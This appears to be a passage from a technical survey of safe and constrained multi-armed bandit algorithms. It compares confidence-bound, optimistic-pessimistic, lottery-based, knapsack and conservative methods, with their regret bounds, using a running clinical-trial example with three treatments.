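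P(at least S harmful outcomes in N plays, if the risk were α) ≥ δ.

So the learner drops an arm when its harm record would be too unlikely for an arm on the limit, and δ sets the threshold. Drawing many scores and keeping the lowest can also approximate a low quantile. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) interpret the repeated draws in their method for continuous actions as a way to compute such quantiles.

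For the proof, Chen and colleagues set δ = 1/(√(8N)·t·log³ t). Their simulations use roughly 1/t instead. After 500 rounds in the example, the different safety indices are:

| Arm | Harmful outcomes | Confidence bound | Quantile, δ from the proof | Quantile, δ = 1/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 of 60 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| B | 240 of 400 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 8 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

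Only the last column excludes B at this point.

### Where the factor 2/3 comes from

With the quantile from the proof, the regret bound becomes

Σ [ (1+ε) · max(Δ, Γ) · log T / max( d(μ‖μ*), (2/3)·d(ν‖α) ) + ξ ],

with the same order of remainder as in the first version. The leading term for B rises from 537 plays to about 806, while the term for C stays at 131.

The factor arises from the cost of making sure that A stays permitted. If an arm's observed harm rate h is above α, the probability in the significance test lies between

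exp(−N·d(h‖α)) / √(8N) and exp(−N·d(h‖α)).

The confidence-bound strategy permits the arm as long as the second expression is at least 1/(t·log³ t). To permit A at least as often, Chen and colleagues divide that threshold by √(8N), which covers the worst case in the first expression. But they then need stronger evidence to exclude B:

N·d(h‖α) > log t + 3·log log t + ½·log(8N).

The proof replaces N in the last term by t, its largest possible value. That adds about ½·log t, so the leading term becomes (3/2)·log t. Dividing by d(ν‖α) gives the factor 2/3 in the bound.

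This step is looser than necessary. B drops out after order log T plays, when ½·log(8N) is only of order log log T and doesn't affect the leading term. At T = 50,000, it takes about 990 plays at a harm rate of 0.6 to exclude B, about 11% more than the 890 for the confidence bound. Kaufmann's *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) keeps the dependence on the number of plays in a term of the same form for ordinary bandits, and proves that BayesUCB matches the Lai–Robbins bound for a broad class of priors. The same treatment would remove the factor 2/3 here.

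Kaufmann's proof does not need the extra √(8N) in δ, because it compares the best arm's index with a target that is slightly below μ* and rises towards it over time. A fixed safety limit does not allow this margin, because the learner excludes A if its index is even slightly above α.

### The practical schedule and its rare bad runs

Chen and colleagues also compared two schedules for lowering δ over time. They used three arms with rewards and risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a limit of 0.5, and 500 runs of 50,000 rounds. One schedule was the theoretical one without its log³ t term, and the other was 1/t. They capped both at α/2 so that the learner would permit every arm at the start.

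Average regret grew logarithmically under both schedules. The practical schedule did better on average, mainly because it dropped the unsafe arm sooner. In the running example at T = 50,000, δ = 1/(t+1) keeps B out after about 430 plays at a harm rate of 0.6, less than half the number needed with the quantile from the proof. The practical schedule also gave the fully Bayesian version its best average results on drug-trial data. But it has no proved regret bound, and in the three-arm comparison it produced a few very bad runs that the theoretical schedule did not. In one, regret reached about 2,100. Each play of a wrong arm adds 0.1 to regret here, so the learner chose wrongly in about 21,000 of the 50,000 rounds.

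Chen and colleagues do not explain these runs, but early bad luck with the best safe arm could have caused them. Suppose A's first ten plays all cause harm, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Under the 1/t schedule, A stays out until about round 1,000. If the next play also causes harm, A stays out until about round 2,000, and each further harmful outcome doubles the wait. Under the theoretical schedule used in the simulation, A returns by about round 115 after ten harmful outcomes.

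Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that ordinary bandit algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins bound cannot avoid the rare runs mentioned earlier, in which early bad luck makes the learner neglect the best arm. For many continuous reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x. For yes/no rewards it falls faster, but still as a power of x. With means of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, it falls about as fast as 1/x^1.36 under KL-UCB. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend upper bounds on these probabilities to much broader classes of rewards. They note that such a run in a clinical trial could expose many patients to inferior treatments.

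The same reasoning applies to harm readings, and an arm on the limit is the worst case. A strategy that gives up an arm with a risk of 0.6 after log T / d(0.6‖0.5) plays will also give up A if A's readings look like those of such an arm for that long. The probability of this is roughly

exp(−log T) = 1/T,

even though the outcomes are yes/no. The expected regret can still be logarithmic, because a loss proportional to T with probability of order 1/T adds only a constant to the average.

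Fan and Glynn show that more exploration makes bad runs rarer. If a UCB algorithm for ordinary bandits explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of regret above x falls at least about as fast as 1/x^(1+b). The corresponding change to the safety index lowers δ from 1/t to 1/t^(1+b). The learner then loses A less often, but it needs about 1 + b times as many plays to exclude B. With b = 0.5, the leading term for B rises from 537 patients to 806.

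## Playing only what is already known to be safe

Every strategy described so far gives treatment B to hundreds of patients before dropping it. Supporters of hard enforcement argue that some systems cannot tolerate this, however quickly the learner improves. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, give the example of power grids, where an operator who adjusts demand to cut costs must keep the grid within its operating limits in every round. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, argue the same for medicine. They call it clearly unethical to prescribe a treatment that may degrade a patient's health, and cite a 2015 remark that no actual clinical trial had yet used the bandit model. They suggest that a guarantee covering every patient could help change that.

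A safe default often exists. A hospital has its current treatment, a company has its current strategy, and a doctor can give a dose of zero. A zero dose prevents harm from the drug itself, but the patient may get worse without treatment.

Hard enforcement usually limits an arm's mean risk, so with a limit of 0.5, half the patients on a permitted treatment may still have the side effect. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, consider this too weak where a higher dose also makes outcomes more variable. They require the actual harm in each round to stay within the limit with a chosen probability. Suppose a toxicity score averages 0.4 at full dose with a noise level of 0.2, and both shrink in proportion to the dose. A limit of 0.5 on the mean permits the full dose, but if each patient's score must stay below 0.5 with probability 99%, their rule permits only about half the dose.

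### The optimistic-pessimistic rule

Under the optimistic-pessimistic rule, the learner computes an upper bound H on each arm's risk, which is the highest risk consistent with the arm's results. It permits an arm only if H ≤ α, and plays the permitted arm with the highest plausible reward U. The rule differs from the doubly optimistic algorithm only in using H instead of the lower bound L. As a result, an arm is excluded until its results show that it is safe, rather than permitted until they show that it is unsafe.

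The learner needs strong evidence before it can permit a treatment. In the earlier example, 8 of the 40 patients on C had the side effect after 500 rounds. With the KL-UCB rule for what counts as plausible, C's H is 0.57, which is above the limit of 0.5, so the learner could not yet permit C. It would need about 60 patients in total at the same rate of harm. The learner could never establish that A is safe, because A's true risk is exactly at the limit and its H would fall to 0.5 only if the data understated that risk.

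With unrelated arms, the learner never tries an arm that it doesn't already know is safe. Before an arm's first play, its H is 1. Suppose the learner knows from the start that C is safe. It learns nothing about A or B by playing C, so it plays C every round. Over 50,000 rounds its regret is 10,000, twice that of a learner that ignores safety and always plays B. The result would be the same if A's risk were 0.1. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, conclude that no method can solve the hard version of the problem for finitely many unrelated arms.

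A learner restricted to what it already knows to be safe can still learn about unknown arms in two ways. If the problem links the arms, playing one gives information about its neighbours. The learner can also play an unknown arm with limited probability and a known safe arm the rest of the time.

### Learning about an action from its neighbours

Suppose the arms are doses of one drug, from 0 to 1, and a dose of x causes the side effect with probability φ·x. The learner knows only that φ is at most 1, so if the probability of the side effect must not exceed 0.5, it can safely give doses up to 0.5. Let the true φ be 0.625, which makes 0.8 the highest safe dose.

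The learner gives 100 patients a dose of 0.5. Their outcomes determine φ to within about 0.2 (two standard errors). If the estimate is close to the truth, φ is at most about 0.825, so doses up to 0.61 are safe. Another 100 patients at that dose reduce the error to 0.13 and raise the highest permitted dose to 0.66. That limit reaches about 0.72 after 500 patients and 0.78 after 10,000.

The learner's dose approaches 0.8 without reaching it. At round t it falls short by an amount proportional to 1/√t, and over T rounds these shortfalls add up to order √T. If the benefit rises in proportion to the dose, regret grows like √T even on this one fixed problem.

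Most work on hard enforcement uses a version of this model with d dimensions. An action x is a list of d numbers, for instance the doses of d drugs in a combined treatment. Its mean reward is θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d·x_d, its mean risk is φ·x, and the learner knows neither θ nor φ. Every play gives information about these shared numbers. The uncertainty about an action's risk is

w(x) = β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

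where V sums the products xxᵀ over all past plays, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and β grows roughly like √(d·log t). The uncertainty is small in directions that the learner has tried often.

### What the margin of the safe action buys

LC-LUCB, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for this model, starts from a known safe action x₀ with reward r₀ and risk ν₀. It also requires every point on the line segment from x₀ to any other action to be available. Risk changes linearly along such a segment, so every point between two safe actions is also safe.

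Let x* be the best safe action and w the uncertainty about its risk. The worst plausible risk of x* can be as high as α + 2w, in which case the learner may not play it. But it may go part of the way from x₀ towards x*. At a fraction γ of the distance, the worst plausible risk is at most ν₀ + γ(α + 2w − ν₀), which is within the limit for

γ = margin / (margin + 2w), with margin = α − ν₀.

If the safe action has a risk of 0.2, as C does, its safety margin is 0.3. The learner can then go 60% of the way with w = 0.1 and 94% of the way with w = 0.01.

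The learner does not know in which direction x* lies, so it needs a reason to move outwards. LC-LUCB provides one by multiplying the width of the reward bound by

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/margin.

This is just enough to make the optimistic reward of the permitted point at least μ*. The action the learner chooses therefore also has an optimistic reward of at least μ*, so the learner's regret in that round is at most the amount by which the bound overstates the action's reward. These amounts add up to order d√T times the widening factor, ignoring logarithmic factors.

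For a safe action with C's reward of 0.3 and risk of 0.2, the factor is 5.7, but it would be 48 if the risk were 0.47. An action just below the limit is safe to play but leaves the learner little room to explore, and a lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues shows that no algorithm can avoid extra regret when the margin is small. If the learner knows that x₀ is safe but not by how much, it can play only x₀ at first to estimate the margin, which adds regret of order log T / margin².

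Khezeli and Bitar use the same idea but define safety through reward. The mean reward must never fall more than a fixed amount, which they call an "exploration budget", below that of a known baseline treatment. Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by adding a random component to the baseline treatment, as large as the budget allows. It plays the treatment that currently looks best only when a lower bound on that treatment's reward meets the safety threshold. With a budget of zero, it could not explore, so even with this approach patients must accept some possible loss. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends such limits to a network of learners, which plays a conservative action whenever it has explored too little or its estimated safe set is empty.

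### Other ways of moving outwards

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) credits the earlier paper by Amani and colleagues with the first regret bound for a limit that applies in every round. In that paper's algorithm, Safe-LUCB, the learner observes its losses but gets no harm readings. A known formula links the risk to the same unknown vector that determines the losses. Safe-LUCB first plays random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the vector is, and then applies the optimistic-pessimistic rule.

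The best length for the random phase depends on how far the best safe action's risk is below the limit. If the learner knows this gap and it is positive, a phase of order log T is enough to keep the action in the permitted set from then on, and regret is of order √T. If the risk is exactly at the limit, each round after T′ random rounds adds regret of order 1/√T′. Total regret is then of order T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3), giving regret of the same order. Amani and colleagues left open whether this rate could be improved. LC-LUCB achieves regret of order √T without a random phase, but it relies on separate measurements of harm, so its bound does not settle the question.

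Safe Linear Thompson Sampling (Safe-LTS) uses harm readings. In each round, the learner draws a random reward vector and plays the best permitted action for that vector, judging risk by its worst plausible value. Since the permitted set is small at first, ordinary draws would rarely make any action in it look as good as x*. Moradipari and colleagues therefore spread the draws more widely, by a factor that increases as the risk limit gets smaller. Their regret bound has order d^(3/2)·√T, the same as for linear Thompson sampling without a safety limit. This is larger than LC-LUCB's bound by a factor of √d. LC-LUCB also had lower regret in simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, each averaged over ten runs.

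Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid the fixed widening factor by combining both attitudes to risk. In each round, their algorithm, ROFUL, does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest plausible reward among all those whose lowest plausible risk is within the limit.
2. It scales this action down towards zero until its highest plausible risk is within the limit.
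3. It plays the scaled action and records the reward and the harm reading.

The learner uses double optimism to choose a direction and pessimism to decide how far to go. The example with one drug has only one direction, and the second step reproduces the slow climb towards 0.8. With several drugs, the learner must also choose their proportions. If the best proportions beat all others by a fixed amount, ROFUL chooses wrong ones only about log² T times. The learner can then concentrate on the best direction, and its regret has no factor for the dimension, only a term of order √T that comes from deciding how far to go.

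This approach suits problems where the limit is not very restrictive. Hutchinson and colleagues found that ROFUL does better in such problems than methods with a fixed widening factor. Later algorithms keep the same basic step. For example, *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) includes a variant of COLTS, Gangrade and Saligrama's constrained Thompson sampling method, that moves from a safe baseline towards an optimistic target as far as a conservative test allows.

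### Smooth functions and optima out of reach

If risk changes gradually between neighbouring actions, observing one action gives information about the others nearby, even if risk is not proportional to anything. SafeOpt needs a few actions known to be safe and a limit on how steeply the unknown function can change. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tests it on movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. The original version requires the reward itself to stay above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to separate safety limits for tuning robots.

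Suppose a machine's risk changes by at most 2 per unit of its speed setting, and the learner has established that the risk at a setting of 0.4 is at most 0.3. If the risk limit is 0.5, every setting within (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1 of 0.4 must be safe, so the learner can add settings from 0.3 to 0.5 to its safe set. Within that set, it looks for settings that might be the best and settings whose measurement might enlarge the set. It then tries the one it is most uncertain about, updates its estimates and repeats the expansion.

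The expansion stops at the edge of an unsafe region. If the machine runs smoothly at low and high speeds but shakes dangerously in between, SafeOpt finds the best low speed and stays there, even if a high speed would be better. The learner could set a high speed directly, but no measurement at low speed can show that it would be safe. A doubly optimistic learner would try a high speed, but would probably also try some of the dangerous speeds.

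SafeOpt's guarantee concerns the best action within the largest set the learner can reach from its starting points. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines this set as the result of expanding the safe set repeatedly until nothing new is added. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) lists the dependence on the starting points among SafeOpt's drawbacks, along with the need to know how steep the functions can be. Its own algorithm, SGP-UCB, avoids these drawbacks but requires a richer set of safe starting points. For linear constraints, the number of starting points has to grow only in proportion to the dimension. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt ignore the steepness limit when computing the safe set. These versions rely on the statistical model alone to predict what an untried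 action will do.

### A lottery over arms

None of this helps with A, B and C, which are unrelated treatments. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), the learner instead chooses a lottery in each round, meaning a probability for every arm, and then plays an arm drawn from it. The limit applies to the expected risk of the lottery, "not the pulled arm".

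Suppose C is known to have a risk of 0.2, and another arm is so unfamiliar that its risk could be 1. If that arm gets probability p and C gets the rest, the lottery is within the limit of 0.5 when

0.2·(1 − p) + 1·p ≤ 0.5, which means p ≤ 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

In general, the largest allowed p is the known arm's safety margin divided by the difference between the unknown arm's worst plausible risk and the known arm's risk. If C's risk were 0.45, the cap would fall to 0.09, and at 0.5 the learner could not explore at all.

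A lottery that picks treatments C and B with equal probability has an expected risk exactly halfway between theirs, even though no single treatment lies between them. Because expected reward and risk are linear in the lottery's probabilities, the method also works when reward and risk are complicated functions of the action.

Pacchiano and colleagues call the version for unrelated arms OPB and the version for the linear model OPLB. OPB computes the highest plausible reward and risk of each arm. Among the lotteries whose pessimistic expected risk is within α, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward. It widens the reward bounds by the same factor as LC-LUCB. OPB's best lottery is easy to compute because it never needs more than two arms, or m + 1 arms if there are m separate limits, but the computation for OPLB can be intractable.

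A lottery that is safe on average can still draw an unsafe arm. If it draws B with probability p = 0.375 and C otherwise, its expected risk is 0.35, but a patient given B faces a risk of 0.6. Learning more about B does not prevent this. After 240 side effects in 400 patients, B's worst plausible risk is 0.71, and the lottery can still draw B with probability up to 0.58. This cap rises towards 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 as the evidence that B is unsafe becomes conclusive.

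The learner eventually plays B three quarters of the time and C the rest, a mixture with the same risk as A but a higher reward. Over 50,000 rounds, about 37,500 patients would get a treatment whose risk exceeds the limit, compared with several hundred under the doubly optimistic strategy. Safe-bandit regret would grow by 0.125 per round. OPB therefore solves a different problem from hard enforcement, and its acceptability as a substitute depends on whether caution towards one patient can offset harm to another.

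### A baseline policy instead of a known safe arm

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows a safe arm. Its main example is a trial of farming methods at several sites over many seasons, where a farmer loses part of the harvest when an experiment fails. The learner knows a baseline policy, such as the current mix of practices, and each arm it recommends must have a mean reward of at least 1 − ε times the baseline's average. The best arm always meets this standard, because its mean reward is at least as high as any average over the arms, but the learner does not know which arm that is.

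Dri-MED uses a high estimate of the baseline's reward, which makes the standard strict. It plays each arm with a probability based on how plausible it is that the arm is the best, and reduces this probability if a lower bound on the arm's reward falls below the standard. The reduction is larger when violations are frequent.

A baseline policy gives weaker protection than a known safe arm. Suppose the baseline splits the sites equally between two methods with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average reward is 0.5, so with ε = 0.1 the standard is 0.45, and half of the baseline's choices would fall below that.

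Dri-MED therefore allows some violations. Das and colleagues prove that their expected number is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of a linear model that links the arms. In simulations with 10 sites, 5 arms and 1,000 seasons, the violation rate fell to zero after an initial exploration period. For a fixed problem, regret is of order log² T, much closer to that of the doubly optimistic strategies than to the √T regret of LC-LUCB. By the definitions used here, this is soft enforcement, although the baseline makes it look like a hard limit.

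### Assumptions and regret bounds

The table leaves out logarithmic factors except in the last row. "Margin" is the safety margin of the known safe arm or action, and r₀ is its reward.

| Method | What the limit applies to | What the learner needs | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Every action | Linear losses, a known link between loss and risk, a convex action set around zero | √T if the best safe action is a known distance below the limit, otherwise T^(2/3) |
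| Safe-LTS | Every action | Linear model with harm readings, a convex action set containing zero | d^(3/2)·√T |
| SEGE | Every action's mean reward | Linear rewards, a known baseline arm, a threshold below its reward | √T |
| LC-LUCB | Every action | Linear model, a known safe action, straight lines from it to all others | (1 + (1 − r₀)/margin)·d√T |
| ROFUL | Every action | Linear model, actions that can be scaled down to zero | d√T / α |
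| Dragazis and Pacchiano's method | The harm that occurs in each round | Known dose-response curve, linear dependence on patient features | d√T |
| SafeOpt | Every action | A smooth function of known steepness, safe starting points | None; converges to the best reachable action |
| OPLB | Expected risk of the lottery | Linear model, a known safe action | (1 + (1 − r₀)/margin)·d√T |
| OPB | Expected risk of the lottery | A known safe arm; the K arms can be unrelated | (1 + (1 − r₀)/margin)·√(KT) |
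| Dri-MED | Expected number of violations, of order d | Linear model, a baseline policy, known noise levels | d²·log² T, divided by a gap and multiplied by a factor for uneven noise |

The guarantees with "every action" in the second column hold with high probability if the model is right. If a drug's side effects rise sharply above some dose, a learner that assumes risk is proportional to dose can choose a dose that exceeds the safety limit but that it calculates to be safe. The doubly optimistic strategy for separate arms doesn't need this assumption.

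The regret bounds also use different benchmarks, the best safe action for LC-LUCB and the best lottery for OPB. In the example, the best lottery earns 0.6 per round instead of A's 0.5. The constants are large. With three arms, 50,000 rounds and C as the known safe arm, the full bound for OPB at 95% confidence is about 64,000, while always playing C has a regret of only 15,000 against the best lottery. The bound falls below the regret of always playing C only after about 1.1 million rounds.

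## Limiting harm on average instead of at every play

OPB and OPLB keep the expected risk of every lottery within the limit. A looser rule limits only the total harm over a run, so the learner can go over the limit on some plays and make up for it on others. Many real limits have this form. An advertiser sets a budget for a whole campaign, a shop that experiments with prices can sell only the stock it has, and a sensor network has limited energy for its readings. It doesn't matter which plays use the money, stock or energy, so a limit on each play would needlessly rule out good options.

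### Why a mixture can earn more

When the limit applies only to total harm, the best plan is often a mixture of arms. For the three treatments, it is the mixture OPB settles on, with B played three quarters of the time and C the rest. This earns 0.6 per round, compared with 0.5 for A at the same average risk. In general, the best mixture consists of the shares p that maximize Σ p·μ while keeping Σ p·ν within α. The solution also gives a penalty weight for risk. Here the weight is 1, because moving a play from C to B adds 0.4 to both reward and risk. B and C tie at this weight, as shown earlier, and each play of A scores 0.1 less than the best mixture. Because B and C tie, the limit determines how often to play each.

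The advantage of alternating between arms can be much larger when there are several limits. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives an example in which each arm earns 1 per play and uses one unit of its own resource. With ten arms and 100 units of each resource, a learner that plays only one arm earns 100, while one that alternates among all ten earns 1,000.

### Limits on the final total

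In a bandit with knapsacks, the learner knows the number of rounds and a budget for each resource, and play stops as soon as it exceeds any budget. Suppose a trial has 50,000 patients and a budget of 25,000 side effects, an average limit of 0.5 per patient. The best mixture earns about 30,000 and A alone earns 25,000. Playing only B still earns about 29,200, although it uses up the budget after about 41,700 patients and the last 8,300 get no treatment. The best single arm is now an unsafe one.

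One of the two algorithms of Badanidiyuru and colleagues keeps a price for each resource and adjusts it as play goes on. In each round, the learner plays the arm that looks most cost-effective at current prices, using the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible consumption. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/budget),

where OPT is the expected reward of the best plan, including plans that react to what is left of the budget. If there are several budgets, the smallest one counts. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

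In the trial, this expression is about 630, or 2% of what the best plan earns. A budget of only 100 side effects would leave little room to learn how to use it. The best plan would then give C to about 500 patients and earn 150, and the expression would be about 47, almost a third of those earnings.

Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, drop the forced stop and allow the total to overshoot slightly. Their model, BwCR, covers more than simple budgets. Each play yields several measurements, and their average over the run has to lie in or near a given convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its points. The objective can reward balance as well as quantity, as when an advertiser wants equal numbers of clicks from different cities.

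Their algorithm is optimistic about both the reward and the risk of each mixture. In each round, the learner considers every mixture whose lowest plausible risk is within the limit, chooses the one with the highest plausible reward and draws an arm from it. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the best mixture is among the candidates, so the chosen mixture's highest plausible reward is at least the best mixture's true reward. The expected reward lost in a round is therefore at most the gap between the chosen mixture's highest plausible reward and its true reward. Over T rounds these gaps add up to order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same bound applies separately to harm above the limit.

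A learner that must not exceed the risk limit can aim for a slightly lower one. If it aims for an average risk of 0.47 instead of 0.5, the best mixture contains less of B and earns 0.57 instead of 0.6. Agrawal and Devanur choose the reduction to match their bound on the overshoot, so that the final average stays within the true limit with high probability.

### Limits on the running total

A limit on the final total allows a learner to do most of the harm early. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to test new versions of its website but needs cash throughout. At no point may its total revenue fall more than 10% below what the current version would have earned. The limit concerns reward, and there are no harm readings. If μ₀ is the mean reward of the current version, the default arm, then the mean rewards of the arms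 played must satisfy

sum over the first t plays ≥ (1 − ε)·μ₀·t for every t, with ε = 0.1.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats revenue above this floor as savings. Suppose the current page earns 0.5 per visitor and the floor is 0.45. Each visitor who sees the current page then adds 0.05 to the savings. A new page might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45 of the savings, so the learner shows the current page to nine visitors before it risks one on the new page. In each round, the learner finds the page with the highest plausible reward and shows it only if a cautious estimate of the savings would stay at zero or above. Otherwise it shows the current page. When a new page earns well, the learner also raises its estimate of what earlier trials of that page earned, so it can explore more.

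A simpler plan would build up all the savings first and then run an ordinary bandit algorithm. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(ε·μ₀), which is 20 here. Conservative UCB adds a term of order K·log T/(ε·μ₀), so its regret on a fixed problem remains logarithmic. The added term can still be larger than the ordinary regret term. In their simulations, the default arm had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the leading part of the added term in their bound is five times the ordinary term.

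They also prove that worst-case regret of order K/(ε·μ₀) is unavoidable even if the floor applies only at the end of the run. Protecting the company throughout therefore doesn't change the worst-case rate much, although it slows early exploration. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) later uses the same name for a stricter rule, which requires the expected reward of every play to reach a fixed fraction of the baseline's.

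If the learner knows the cost of each play in advance, it can guarantee that its running average cost stays within a limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint* (Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis, 2015) does this by playing mixtures in blocks. With the risks of B and C as known costs, a random draw might pick B first and break the 0.5 limit at once, but the block C, B, B, B has running averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.47 and 0.5. Repeating this block gives the best mixture and never raises the running average above 0.5.

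They prove a lower bound like that of Lai and Robbins for any strategy that obeys the limit and does reasonably well on every problem. It requires experiments with arms outside the best mixture that could belong in it if their rewards were higher. A would have to earn more than 0.6, so the learner must play it at least about

log T / d(0.5‖0.6) = 10.82 / 0.0204 ≈ 530 times

in a long run of 50,000 rounds. The roles of the treatments are reversed. Under a limit on every play, the learner tries B about 537 times by the leading term and settles on A. Here it tries A about 530 times and settles on B and C. Burnetas and colleagues also give a strategy that matches their bound in the long run for normally distributed rewards with known variances. But a price list can supply the costs in advance, whereas only experience reveals how often a new drug causes side effects.

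When costs are random, the learner can adjust its choices as it goes. In Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, the learner tracks the total excess over the limit so far and penalizes high-cost arms more heavily as that excess grows. It also aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks like 1/√t. These margins add up to a total that grows like √t and eventually offsets the early excess, so the expected total cost is within the limit from some round onwards.

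Liu and colleagues prove that their bound on the excess reaches zero at a round that doesn't depend on the length of the run. This round can come very late, after about a million rounds with a single limit and a safety margin of 0.3. The learner must also see how much each arm would count against the limit in the current round before it chooses, which is possible with posted prices but not with side effects.

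### When one play can make up for another

Chen and colleagues object to aggregate limits in clinical trials and illustrate the problem with two arms. The first has a mean reward of 1/2 and no risk. The second has a reward and a risk of 1, so it always works and always does harm. Under an aggregate limit of 0.1, the best plan plays the second arm in a tenth of all rounds, which harms 5,000 patients over 50,000 rounds. This plan is the best one even when both arms are fully known, so more data don't reduce the share of patients harmed. Safe-bandit regret rises by 0.9 with each play of the second arm, and a doubly optimistic learner therefore plays it only a logarithmic number of times.

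Even with a limit on the running total of harm, the learner can play the harmless arm nine times, then the harmful one, and repeat the pattern for as long as the trial lasts.

The objection is convincing when each play affects a different person. A harmless treatment for one patient does nothing for the next patient, who gets the harmful one. Zonlex, by contrast, both bears the loss on one visitor and keeps the gain from another. An aggregate limit makes sense if the same party bears all the harm and only the total matters to that party. This is usually true of losses of money or energy, but not of side effects spread over many patients.

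Random assignment weakens the objection somewhat. If a lottery gives every patient the second arm with probability 0.1, each patient has a 10% risk of harm and a 55% chance of benefit before the draw. A single drug with the same figures would be safe by the standard of Chen and colleagues, and better than the first arm. Patients who accept the lottery in advance might reasonably see no difference between the two. But after the draw, the doctor knows that this treatment will harm this patient and has a harmless one available, whereas nobody knows beforehand whom the single drug will harm. The defence also requires a real lottery in each round, which a limit on total harm doesn't guarantee, because harming the first 5,000 patients could also meet the limit.

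### How many unsafe plays the mixture methods make

A method designed to limit harm on average might still make few unsafe plays in practice, especially if the best mixture consists of one safe arm. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing their doubly optimistic strategy with Agrawal and Devanur's algorithm and a version of OPB. They used the same type of confidence bound for all three and ran each 100 times for 50,000 rounds. The four arms had risks of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so with α = 0.5 only the fourth was unsafe.

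In the first test, each arm's mean reward equalled its risk. The third arm yields an average reward of 0.5 per round, and so does an equal mixture of the second and fourth. Chen and colleagues mention these two plans, but any mixture with an average risk of 0.5 does equally well. Nothing in the mixture methods favours a plan without the fourth arm, and their unsafe plays grew in proportion to T. This result mainly confirms that the methods are designed for different goals.

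The second test is more informative because the aims agree. Chen and colleagues raised the third arm's reward to 0.6, so playing it alone gives 0.1 more reward per round than the best mixture without it. The doubly optimistic strategy made roughly 550 unsafe plays, close to the predicted 537. The match is close partly because the simulated bounds leave out the log log term. Each mixture method made at least 8,000 unsafe plays, or 16% of all rounds.

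Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger set of plans that the mixture methods must search. A doubly optimistic learner can drop the fourth arm once the harm readings show that its risk is above 0.5. A mixture method must also establish that mixtures containing the arm earn less, because an unsafe arm can still belong in the best mixture. The test covers only one set of arms, so the factor of about fifteen may not hold for others. Still, the test shows that a method for limiting average harm can be a poor substitute for one that limits harm at every play, even when the best plan is to play one safe arm.

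### Learning the right proportions

Mixtures also make learning harder, because the learner needs to know how often to play each arm as well as which arms to play. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study this in a setting where each arm must earn a minimum amount on average over several kinds of users. Their example is a film platform that owes each content provider a certain revenue. The platform can meet this obligation by showing a provider's films mainly to users who like them almost as much as the best alternative.

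They propose two algorithms:

- OLP is optimistic about both total reward and the minimums. Its regret is of order log² T, but its total shortfall from the minimums can reach order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.
- OPLP is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about the minimums. Its shortfall is of order log² T and its regret can reach order √T.

If the best plan exceeds every minimum by a margin, regret and shortfall are both of order log² T. Otherwise, a total of order √T can be unavoidable. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a problem with three arms and three kinds of users and prove that every strategy has regret plus shortfall of at least order √T on some problem close to it. They don't let a surplus in one round cancel a shortfall in another.

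The three treatments show where the square root comes from. The best share of B is

(α − ν_C) / (ν_B − ν_C) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75,

so it depends on the exact risks of both arms. After t rounds the learner knows these only to within about 1/√t. Its mixture is therefore slightly too risky or slightly too cautious, by a similar amount, and over T rounds the errors add up to order √T. A learner that wants a single safe arm only has to find out whether B's risk is above the limit. Its exact size doesn't matter, so regret and unsafe plays can both stay logarithmic. Burnetas and colleagues get logarithmic regret with mixtures because known costs fix the proportions in advance.

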